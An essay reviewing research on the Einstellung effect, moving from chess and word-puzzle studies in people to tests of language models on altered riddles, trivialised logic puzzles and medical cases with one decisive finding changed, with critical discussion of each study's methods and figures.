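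These puzzles make the lesson from the blunders less reassuring. The misleading puzzles were extinction problems because "home" doesn't go with "shot", which anyone could check in a moment. The high-knowledge students had 30 seconds after the third word appeared and still did badly. Seeing that the familiar answer fails may lead a person to reject it without bringing another to mind. A chess player who gives up on one corner can look at the rest of the board, but someone who gives up on "home" can only search their own memory.

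But the students were hardly experts. Fifteen correct answers out of 45 were enough to put a student in the high-knowledge half, and the best score was 32. Bilalić and colleagues object that even a true baseball expert is not an expert at word puzzles, particularly ones written so that baseball knowledge will mislead. Wiley accepts a version of this point, saying that the study didn't test how well experts solve creative problems in their own field. The study is good evidence that knowledge can produce a mental set without any laboratory practice, but weaker evidence about how skill affects a skilled person's work.

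### Whether skill makes people more or less rigid

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that "the way to avoid inflexibility is not less expertise but more." Their results mostly support this for chess. Part of the strongest players' advantage in the second experiment came from seeing the best move immediately, which left them no familiar move to abandon. They were also more likely to find the best move when they hadn't seen it immediately. On three of the four harder positions, some players saw the best move at once and others didn't. International Masters and grandmasters who hadn't seen it at once went on to find it in 11 of 12 cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32.

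The effect seems to depend on how hard the better answer is for that person. In the second experiment, many average players missed the better answer in a fifth, easier position, while every expert found it. In harder positions, even the strongest players can miss it. For a third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues recruited twelve specialists in one line of play. They first solved a position in which a standard plan worked, then one in which a bishop on a different square made the plan bad. In the third position, the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had also moved, which made the plan good again. Most players considered the plan and dismissed it. Four of the five grandmasters found that it worked, but the fifth and all seven weaker players did not.

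This may reflect knowledge rather than flexibility. A grandmaster has probably seen the three-move mate many times. If so, it comes to mind more nearly as easily as smothered mate, and the grandmaster knows two good patterns where a Candidate Master knows one. Bilalić and colleagues largely accept this. They think strong players store rare patterns well enough to recall them in the few seconds they spend looking. In their third experiment, they tried to compare players who knew the line about equally well. The grandmasters still judged the resulting positions more accurately, so flexibility and knowledge remain hard to separate. The distinction may not matter much in practice, since the stronger player is less likely to miss the better move either way.

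In a different experiment, experts' attention was very sensitive to small changes. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, made two versions of each of eight positions by replacing a bishop with a knight, which shifted the best move to another part of the board. Within their first five fixations, experts were already looking more at the relevant part, while novices weren't. Experts found the best move 93% of the time and novices 52%. But each player saw only one version of a position, and the positions weren't designed to include a tempting inferior solution. So experts readily notice an important detail when they haven't already settled on a familiar answer.

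The evidence that expertise can make people less flexible comes mainly from tasks whose rules have changed. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) collects several cases. Expert bridge players had more difficulty than novices adapting to a new bidding procedure. Waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging how the surface of a liquid lies in a tilted glass. Accountants who had just read about a tax rule that disallowed certain standard deductions were less likely than novices to apply it correctly.

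Bilalić and colleagues reply that bridge with new rules is a new game and that serving drinks isn't the same skill as judging angles. They add that a better controlled replication of the liquid study found the opposite. The rule change hurt the bridge experts more than the novices, but the experts still played better.

Their reply works less well for the accountants, who were applying tax law, their own field. In the chess studies, the rules had not changed, and a stronger player was likely to know the better answer. The new tax rule, however, made some of the accountants' knowledge wrong. More expertise therefore probably reduces rigidity when the better answer is part of that expertise, but may increase it when a new fact makes some of that expertise wrong. An operator's correction to a model is much more like the new tax rule, so the chess results give little reason to expect that stronger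 models will follow corrections better.

### What frees an expert

Removing the familiar solution was the most reliable remedy in the chess studies. Every expert who had missed the three-move mate found it when smothered mate became impossible. But the earlier problem still slowed them down. Players who had failed the critical problem knew the position better, yet they took an average of 78 seconds on the extinction problem, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who came to it fresh.

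Asking for a better solution did much less. The chess players were clearly told to find the shortest win, and they tried to. Luchins's "Don't be blind" helped many children who hadn't been looking for a shortcut, but telling people to look can do little if they are already looking in the wrong place. Bilalić and McLeod advise people to remember that they are susceptible to the effect. This advice may be sensible, but their chess experiments didn't test it.

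Taking a break may be the wrong advice for people with long-standing knowledge. In Wiley's second experiment, forty people tried the word puzzles twice, with half retrying straight away and half after about ten minutes of other tasks. After a break, low-knowledge people solved 21% of the misleading puzzles they had missed the first time, compared with 7% without a break. High-knowledge people improved more overall when they carried on without one. Wiley suggests that a baseball fan's knowledge, unlike a misleading word shown in the laboratory, becomes active again as soon as the puzzle reappears. The fan would have to keep pushing the baseball answer aside, which is easier without interruption.

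The detailed figures don't fit this explanation very well. Some of the forty people had seen misleading words beforehand. Among the high-knowledge people who had not, the break made almost no difference on the misleading baseball puzzles. They solved 11% of the missed puzzles with a break and 12% without. The big drop, from 56% to 21%, was on puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball. With only about five people in each condition, the result may be due to chance differences between the groups. The figures suggest that a break can't be relied on to free an expert from a mental set, but they don't show that it does harm.

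A partner may help an expert more than another attempt would. In *When two heads are better than one expert*, Wiley and Jolly (2003) suggest that high-knowledge people do better on these word puzzles with a partner. The attention account would predict this if the partner doesn't share the expert's first idea, because the partner then has no reason to keep searching where that idea leads.

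## Famous riddles and puzzles with a changed detail

A chess player who has seen smothered mate many times thinks of it before looking for anything better. The closest equivalent for a language model is a famous question, because the answer probably appeared many times in the model's training text. Researchers can change one detail of the question and see whether the model still gives the old answer.

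### Riddles without their trick

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a plain reading gives the answer. In one original, the answer is a map, because it has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and water but no fish. The altered version includes the houses, trees and fish, so the answer is the Earth. In another original, the name for a fly without wings is "a walk". The altered version gives the fly wings, so the answer is "a fly".

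Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the nine, graded the replies, and its grades closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them. A hundred adults at Princeton University also answered six questions each on paper, with no time limit.

The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right, compared with 50.5% of the originals. Giving a trick answer to a question that didn't need one accounted for 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles.

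The experiment didn't test whether people resist a mental set better than models do. Only 8 of the 600 trials involved a riddle the participant already knew, and the researchers excluded those, so the participants had no learned answer to overcome. A fairer comparison would use people who had memorized the 30 originals beforehand. The human scores do show that the altered riddles are fairly easy for someone who isn't thinking of the old answer.

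The model scores are limited in a different way, because they cover only quick answers given without reasoning mode. The researchers had to turn that mode off for one model, Qwen3.5, because its replies took too long to finish.

The 90.8% also doesn't measure how often replies repeated the old answer, because the graders recorded whether a reply used a trick and counted a newly invented trick the same as the old one. In a few pairs, the old answer is still valid. One original riddle asks what a prisoner can say to survive if he will be hanged for a lie and beheaded for the truth. The solution is "I'll be hanged", which can't consistently be either true or false. In the altered version, he goes free if he tells the truth, but the old paradox would still save him, and the graders accepted it.

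### Does remembering the riddle cause the error?

If models go wrong because they remember the original riddle, they should do worst on altered versions of the riddles they remember best. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. A model that had never seen a riddle would be unlikely to guess the exact wording of the rest. All nine models almost perfectly completed a riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were others that no model could complete.

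The researchers compared how well the model recalled each puzzle, measured by how closely its continuation matched the real text, with how often it answered correctly. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. When recall was better by one standard deviation, the odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, and the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high.

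For a model with an 85% chance of solving an original, the first ratio raises that chance to about 89%. For a model with a 50% chance of solving the altered version, the second lowers it to about 43%. The effects are modest, but they go in opposite directions. If the well-remembered riddles were simply easier, or the models with good recall simply more capable, better recall should have come with higher accuracy on both versions.

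This is still a correlation, since nobody changed what the models had memorized. The test also measures memory for a riddle's wording, but a model may have learned the answer without learning the exact words. Qwen3.5 paraphrased many of the riddles closely but reproduced only one of the 30 almost word for word.

The table gives the results for each model. The figures for people are included for comparison.

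| Solver | Originals recalled almost word for word | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
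| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most original riddles but the fewest altered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, scored 23 percentage points higher on the altered riddles. The three models with the worst recall all did better on the altered riddles than every other model except Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still solved 86% of the altered ones. A model can therefore remember a riddle without repeating its usual answer, just as grandmasters know smothered mate but still find the shorter mate. The study doesn't establish why Gemini did better. It may reason more carefully about the wording, or its training may have included altered riddles, which people often post online to make fun of models.

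### Puzzles made trivial

The changed riddles no longer need a trick to solve. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made a similar change to 97 well-known logic and mathematics puzzles. They edited each one as little as possible to make the answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

In the original version of one puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third reverses the state of every third one, and so on. At the end, 10 lockers are open. The altered puzzle stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

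Four people graded the answers of ten models. The table shows five of the models in order of release. The last two columns are counts of replies to the 97 trivial puzzles.

| Model version | Originals solved | Trivial versions solved | Replies containing material from the original | Wrong replies that nearly copy the original solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 | 31 |
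| o1, December 2024 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 | 22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 | 20 |
| o3, April 2025 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted | not counted |

All ten models did worse on the easy versions. The drop ranged from 13 percentage points for o3 to 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to the paper's table of scores, though its text gives smaller figures. Scores fell even in o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering.

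The last two columns are more informative than the scores because they help separate persistence from ordinary mistakes. Malek and colleagues use "context corruption" for a reply that includes wrong or unnecessary material from the original puzzle. They divide these replies into three groups: those that still reach the correct answer, those that are wrong and follow the original solution almost exactly, which they call "delirium", and those that are wrong in some other way.

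Combining these counts with the scores shows that most of the wrong replies contained material from the original puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 of the trivial puzzles wrong, and 30 of those replies contained such material. For o1, it was 32 of 39. Across the eight models whose replies the graders checked for this, the share ranged from 73% to 91%. So most of the mistakes were not random slips, although a wrong reply can contain old material without giving the old answer.

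The scores probably exaggerate how often models fail on changed puzzles in general. The people writing the easy versions had instructions to keep editing each puzzle until large models still gave the original solution, so the set tended to exclude puzzles that models handled well.

The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting but the same logic, and every model they tested did better on the rewritten ones. This again suggests that familiar wording was part of the problem. But this time the selection favored higher scores, because the researchers kept a rewrite only if the model that wrote it could solve it.

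### Where the old solution enters

One of o1's replies shows in detail how a model can apply an old solution to a changed puzzle. The original puzzle describes Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. The reader then has to pick the more likely of two statements. Option A is that she is a bank teller, and option B is that she is a bank teller and also campaigns as a feminist.

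Many people choose B because it fits the description. The correct answer is A, because two things can't both be true more often than one of them is:

P(bank teller and feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)

The altered puzzle states in the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement and reduces option B to that fact alone. B is therefore certain, while A is a guess about her job.

o1 chose A. Its reply starts reasonably enough, by identifying the question as a version of the well-known Linda problem. The old solution enters in the next sentence, which lists the two options from what the reply calls "the classic form". Option B is once again a bank teller who is also a feminist. Everything after that is a good explanation of the original puzzle. The reply says that an extra condition can't make an event more likely, writes out the inequality above, and explains why people find this hard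 to accept. It then concludes that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller, without ever going back to option B as the user wrote it.

The mistake is thus in the reading of the question, and the probability reasoning that follows is sound. However, o1 does its extended working before it writes the reply, so we can't tell from the reply whether that working registered the new option B at some point.

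Sometimes the old method still gives the right answer to the altered puzzle. In another original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all 47 end up maroon.

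o1 didn't notice this simple pairing. It used the standard proof for the original, which takes the number of purple chameleons plus twice the number of yellow ones and finds the remainder after dividing by 3. No meeting can change this remainder. The altered island starts with 15 + 2 × 15 = 45, which leaves 0. An all-maroon island also leaves 0, while an all-purple or all-yellow one doesn't. o1 concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. That is correct, but the argument shows only that the remainder doesn't rule it out.

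This is much like using Luchins's long formula on a critical problem. A test that grades only final answers would miss it. Six of o1's correct replies to the trivial puzzles contained such leftover material.

### Altered puzzles that still need some reasoning

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles, trying to change the answers while keeping the original reasoning. They tested eleven models. Of the six commercial models, which dated from October 2024 to May 2025, o3 did best, solving 59.7% of the altered puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. The five smaller open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral to 49.7% for Qwen.

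The researchers write that the leading models were close to perfect on the original puzzles and that people did better than models on the altered ones. But they give no score for people to compare with the one in the riddle experiment. The bars marked "human" in their chart show how human graders scored the models' answers.

In one altered riddle, a condemned man has to choose between a room with a "fireplace of raging fires", a room of trained shooters with loaded guns, and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual version the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they must be dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all gave the usual answer, the lions, and justified it by claiming that lions would be dead or harmless after three days without food. Lions can easily survive that long.

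The example also shows a weakness of the test. The expected answer is the first room, because the fire is in a fireplace, but the wording is so garbled that a careful reader could miss this. A model that rejected the lions but picked the wrong one of the other two rooms would score the same as one that repeated the old answer. Because the main measure is plain accuracy, it is hard to tell how much of o3's 40% error rate was due to persistence.

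An altered puzzle about ants raises a similar doubt. In the original, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in 2 of the 8 cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. The three models still answered 3/4. But one reply explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", as a reader might correct a typing error, so its answer did not come from overlooking the changed words.

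The scores give some support to the idea that extended reasoning helps. o3 solved 48 puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. The difference was smaller between Google's models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 33 that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed, and Flash solved 18 that Pro missed. The models in each pair also differ in other ways, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

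### Models from the second half of 2026

The models in these three studies all predate the second half of 2026. The best evidence on newer ones comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of simple questions, with results published in November. It has 544 questions, more than half with images, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of its answers right, Gemini 4 Neon 96.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%.

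In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of using the changed detail. There were 5,552 wrong answers in 58,752 attempts, so these errors made up about 0.8% of all answers. Misreading images was far more common, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers.

The failure therefore still occurs, but the 0.8% can't be compared with the 49% of altered riddles that earlier models got wrong. Most of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* have nothing to do with famous puzzles, and Kelly and colleagues don't report how many do. Models made this error about 15% of the time they had the chance if one question in twenty allowed it, and about 4% of the time if one in five did.

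The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, gave wrong answers on only 2.2% of its attempts, so old answers and false premises can account for errors on at most 2.2% of them. The two weakest models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, produced about a third of all the wrong answers.

The 8% is approximate because Claude Fable 5.2 assigned the causes and read only one wrong answer for each question that a model failed. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had answered wrong, which makes the test harder than a random sample of simple questions. But most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so the selection didn't target them directly.

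The main scores come from models using high reasoning effort, whereas the riddle experiment used no reasoning. This difference probably matters a great deal. Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July 2026, answered 83.8% of questions correctly with high effort and 55.0% with minimal reasoning. Those figures cover every kind of question, so they don't show how much reasoning helps with altered puzzles, but an operator who turns reasoning off to save time or money shouldn't assume the higher scores still apply.

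People sometimes made the same sort of mistake. While choosing the questions, Kelly and colleagues gave them to human volunteers, who answered without any tools. One question asked about an event that had never happened, and three of the four people who tried it named a real treaty. This is only one question, but it suggests that people can also answer the question they expected to see rather than the one they were asked.

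Researchers also need to check that a model can solve the original puzzle. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) collected 23,777 unaltered puzzles from an online forum and compared nine models on a shared set of 255. The best, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8%. If researchers altered puzzles like these and reported only accuracy, many of the errors would reflect difficulty rather than habit. Running the 30 riddle pairs on the late-2026 models, with reasoning on and off, would take little effort and would show how much of the habit is left.

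## Medical cases with one decisive finding changed

In medicine, the familiar answer often comes from a pattern rather than a memorized text. A drowsy patient who takes blood thinners may be bleeding inside the skull, and a doctor who has often seen this combination will quickly suspect it. Researchers have given models cases that fit such a pattern except for one finding that should change the decision.

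### The surgeon riddle and the settled dilemma

In a well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital can't operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Shelly Soffer and colleagues altered this riddle for *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, published in July 2025. According to Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where part of the team works, the surgeon in their version is explicitly the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be his mother.

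The team also changed a well-known ethics case in which religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. In the new version the parents have already agreed, so there is no dilemma. Many models still recommended overriding the parents' refusal. They must have carried the refusal over from the original case, much as o1 carried over the original wording of the Linda problem. Disbelief is an unlikely explanation, because there is nothing odd about parents agreeing to a transfusion.

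Mount Sinai gives no counts, so these examples show that the error happens but not how often.

### A patient without a brain

Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, mARC-QA, in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and kept a question only if at least two of three physicians thought a new medical graduate could reasonably answer it.

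The questions contain three kinds of trap. Some combine a familiar warning sign with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. Some make immediate treatment tempting but leave out information that a doctor would need first. Others give a measurement near the usual cutoff for treatment, but for a patient to whom that cutoff doesn't apply. About half of the questions include the option to seek more information.

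In one question, a 40-year-old man has no brain because of an invented disorder called "Nobrain syndrome". He is on life support and lethargic, and he takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. A recording of his brain's electrical activity lacks a rhythm that healthy people show. The options are a CT scan to look for bleeding in the skull, an MRI to look for a stroke, another recording, more medical history, and plasma with vitamin K to reverse the warfarin. The correct answer is more history, since he may have been lethargic for a long time.

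Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, later wrote out the logic of this question. In plain words, it goes like this:

1. Drowsiness in a patient on blood thinners usually suggests a brain bleed.
2. A brain bleed requires a brain.
3. This patient has no brain.
4. So he can't have a brain bleed, and the usual suspicion doesn't apply.

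The first step is a rule of thumb that a definite fact can override, so anyone who acts on the rule without checking for such a fact will get the case wrong.

GPT-4o chose the plasma and vitamin K. Kim and colleagues reproduce its reply, which cites the lethargy and the abnormal recording as signs of a possible bleed inside the skull. GPT-4o avoided the CT scan, the option designed as the trap, but still based its choice on a possible brain bleed. A count of how often models picked the CT scan would have missed this error.

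The question is strange enough to allow other explanations, though. A person without a brain can't be lethargic, so a reader might assume the description contains a mistake.

Some of the other wrong answers look less like habit. One question describes a four-year-old boy who was born without a left arm and lost his right arm below the elbow a month ago. He now has two broken legs and a very low blood pressure reading from the right arm. The correct choice is to start fluids, but o1 chose to repeat the measurement on his forehead and mentioned special cuffs for this that don't exist. Kim and colleagues attribute this answer to a habit of rechecking doubtful readings. But o1's answer took the missing limbs into account, so its clearest error was the invented equipment. Doubting the reading may also have been a mistake, because a blood pressure cuff normally goes around the upper arm, and the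 boy still has his right upper arm.

### How physicians and models scored

Five physicians averaged 66% on the test. The best models from around the end of 2024 scored lower, with DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%.

The physicians had two hours, or 72 seconds per question. Since time pressure seems to make people more rigid, the physicians might have done better without the limit.

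On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%, almost the same as its score on the whole test. The physicians averaged 36% on those questions. If the traps worked the same way on doctors and models, these questions should also have been harder for DeepSeek-R1. The result gives no sign that the same features misled both, though 20 questions are too few to be sure.

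Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their expert reviewers checked the medical content but not whether the questions measure the Einstellung effect. Checking that would require the original version of each question, with the decisive finding unchanged. If a model orders a CT scan both for a man with a brain and for the same man without one, it has kept the learned answer. If it solves the second case when the warfarin and aspirin are removed, the familiar warning sign probably caused the error. The researchers ran neither test, so mARC-QA measures accuracy on questions designed to be misleading but can't give a persistence rate.

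### Stronger reasoning models on the same questions

In January 2026, Shidara and colleagues, who include most of the original team, reported results for newer models on the same 100 questions. They set each reasoning model to its highest level of effort. Claude 4.1 Opus did best, with 75%. Its score did not differ reliably from the physicians' 66%, and neither did the scores of GPT-5.1, Grok-4-Fast-Reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence that these models and physicians perform equally well, because with only five physicians, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

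GPT-5.1 avoided the forehead mistake and chose to treat the boy based on his condition. A strong reasoning model also worked out that a man without a brain can't have a brain bleed.

Claude 4.1 Opus still got a quarter of the answers wrong. The researchers asked every question 15 times, changing only the patient's age by a few days. Of the 20 questions that most physicians had missed, the model was consistently right on 11, consistently wrong on 5 and inconsistent on 4. A doctor who checked one of those five answers by asking again would usually get another wrong answer.

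Shidara and colleagues credit the improvement to better reasoning, and models without a reasoning mode did poorly. But the questions had been public since early 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them. Testing the models on new questions would show how much of the improvement, if any, came from that.

### Building pairs of cases

Unlike mARC-QA, MedEinst includes the original items. Chen and colleagues started with 226,814 simulated patients covering 49 diseases. Each record listed probabilities for several possible diagnoses. They kept only the patients whose true diagnosis and closest alternative were less than half a percentage point apart in probability.

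A language model then rewrote each record as a patient's own description and picked out the one phrase that most favored the true diagnosis over the rival. It replaced that phrase with a finding typical of the rival and left the rest unchanged. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each altered case, and the pair of original and altered cases stayed in the set only if at least two of the models accepted the rival diagnosis for the altered case. This left 5,383 pairs. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 of them and approved 96.1%.

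In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old male smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. In the original, he and a relative have each had a collapsed lung before, and the diagnosis is another collapsed lung. The altered version keeps the relative's history but replaces the patient's earlier collapsed lung with a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lungs. The model that Chen and colleagues use as an example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

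The new diagnosis is reasonable, but the old one remains possible. An earlier clot doesn't protect anyone from a collapsed lung, and this man is young, smokes and has a family history of collapsed lungs. Yet the researchers treat the clot as ruling one out. They also gave the judging models lenient instructions, naming the expected diagnosis and asking whether the evidence made it "plausible and likely", which could be true of two diagnoses at once. Chen and colleagues don't report how doctors would diagnose the cases without knowing the expected answer, so it's hard to say how many cases have a second defensible answer.

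### What happened to GPT-5's correct diagnoses

GPT-5 diagnosed 54.30% of the originals correctly, which is about 2,923 of the 5,383. On the altered versions of those cases:

- It kept the old diagnosis about 1,516 times, or 51.87%. This is its persistence rate.
- It switched to the correct new diagnosis about 849 times, or 29%.
- It gave some third diagnosis about 558 times, or 19%.

GPT-5 therefore got both versions right in only 15.78% of all the pairs.

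The table gives the same breakdown for all 17 systems that Chen and colleagues tested. Fifteen are single models, and the other two, MDAgent and DyLAN, are set-ups in which several copies of Qwen3-32B discuss each case. The last three columns divide the pairs whose original case the system got right, and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| System | Originals correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Switched correctly | Gave a third diagnosis |
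|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Kimi K2 | 48% | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| QwQ-32B | 41% | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 41% | 54% | 29% | 18% |
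| Qwen3-235B | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| GLM-4.6 | 40% | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 28% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 7% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| DyLAN | 32% | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| MDAgent | 30% | 40% | 35% | 25% |

Both set-ups in which copies of a model discussed a case kept the old diagnosis slightly less often than Qwen3-32B did alone, and MDAgent had the highest share of correct switches in the table. These figures don't support Chen and colleagues' argument that discussion strengthens the shared first impression. Discussion did, however, make the systems worse at diagnosing the original cases.

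### Overlooking a finding and explaining it away

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning behind the errors of three models, including its own, and people checked some of the classifications. They distinguish three types of failure, which also guided how they built a corrective agent. In "blindness", the reasoning never mentions the decisive finding. In "underthinking", it mentions the finding but doesn't work out what follows from it. In "overthinking", it includes a made-up reason why the finding still fits the old diagnosis.

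In the chest pain case, a blind answer would discuss the pain, the smoking and the relative's collapsed lung without mentioning the clot. An underthinking answer would mention the clot only as one of the patient's past illnesses. An overthinking answer might claim that the clot had weakened the lung.

For GPT-5, the researchers attribute a little over 35% of errors to blindness, 43% to underthinking and 22% to overthinking. They describe the last two figures as shares of the cases in which the model acknowledged the finding, but all three figures add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of all errors. If so, GPT-5 mentioned the decisive finding in nearly two thirds of the cases it got wrong.

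GPT-5 more often included the important fact in its reasoning but gave it too little weight. This fits poorly with the researchers' view that strong models filter out unexpected evidence before they begin to reason. It also differs somewhat from the chess experiments, where players who missed the shorter mate spent little time looking at the squares it needed. A finding that the reasoning leaves out may still have influenced the model's answer.

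### Whether stronger models are more rigid

Chen and colleagues sum up their results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They think a more capable model learns the usual patterns of disease more thoroughly and so is less likely to revise its initial diagnosis. Their main evidence is that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnosed more of the original cases than the other models did, but kept the old diagnosis more than half the time when the decisive finding was changed.

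The rest of their results do little to support this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a persistence rate of 43%, below those of Qwen3-14B and several medical models that are much weaker overall. Baichuan-M2, a medical model of moderate size, had the highest rate, at 66%. Among the Qwen3 models, the rate fell from 54% for the smallest to 43% for the two larger ones. The researchers report no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness.

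Weak models also have an advantage on this measure because they often give a third diagnosis, one that is neither the old answer nor the new correct one. Lingshu-7B had the lowest persistence rate of the single models, 37%, mainly because it made more unrelated mistakes. It switched to the correct diagnosis only 21% of the time, less often than GPT-5.

Longpre and colleagues' memorization ratio avoids this by leaving out answers that give a third diagnosis. By that measure, GPT-5 chose the old diagnosis 64% of the time, Lingshu-7B 63% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 59%. Across the 15 single models, skill on the original cases has a correlation of about 0.5 with the plain persistence rate (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but about 0 with the memorization ratio. So the apparent link between skill and rigidity comes largely from weak models making other errors.

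Another problem is that the researchers chose cases in which two diagnoses were nearly tied. Even the best models got only 54% of the original cases right, so the old diagnosis was hardly an answer they knew well. By contrast, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reports that 21 models all reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

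A model with no habit could still have a persistence rate of 50%. If it narrowed each case down to the two competing diagnoses and picked one at random, then among the cases it originally got right, it would give the old diagnosis for half of the altered versions. GPT-5's rate of 52% is therefore weaker evidence of habit than it seems.

Chance can't explain everything. When GPT-5 gave one of the two diagnoses, it chose the old one 64% of the time, even though the changed finding favored the new one. According to the probabilities in the patient records, the altered cases should also have been easier than the originals, because the change broke a near-tie between the two diagnoses. GPT-5's lean toward the old diagnosis may reflect a preference for particular diseases. One sign of this is that almost every model had high rates for pneumonia and pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart,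 while the rates for influenza varied a lot.

In the same month, Shidara and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that stronger reasoning makes models more flexible. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was in both studies, did about as well as physicians on mARC-QA but had the second-highest persistence rate in MedEinst. The disagreement must therefore come at least partly from differences between the tests.

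The most likely reason is that the tests make different kinds of changes. In the mARC-QA example, the decisive fact makes the familiar answer impossible, and a model that reasons step by step can catch the contradiction. In the chest pain case, the new finding only changes the odds. The model has to weigh an old clot against a relative's collapsed lung, and more reasoning may only produce more arguments for its first impression. A lack of reasoning doesn't explain Gemini's result, because Chen and colleagues also told every model to reason step by step.

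More training may also strengthen the familiar answer, while better reasoning makes a model more likely to check it. That would fit the results on the altered riddles, where Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning did worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. It might also explain why the three larger medical models had persistence rates of 54% to 66%, since extra medical training would strengthen the usual diagnoses. But those models differ from the general ones in other ways.

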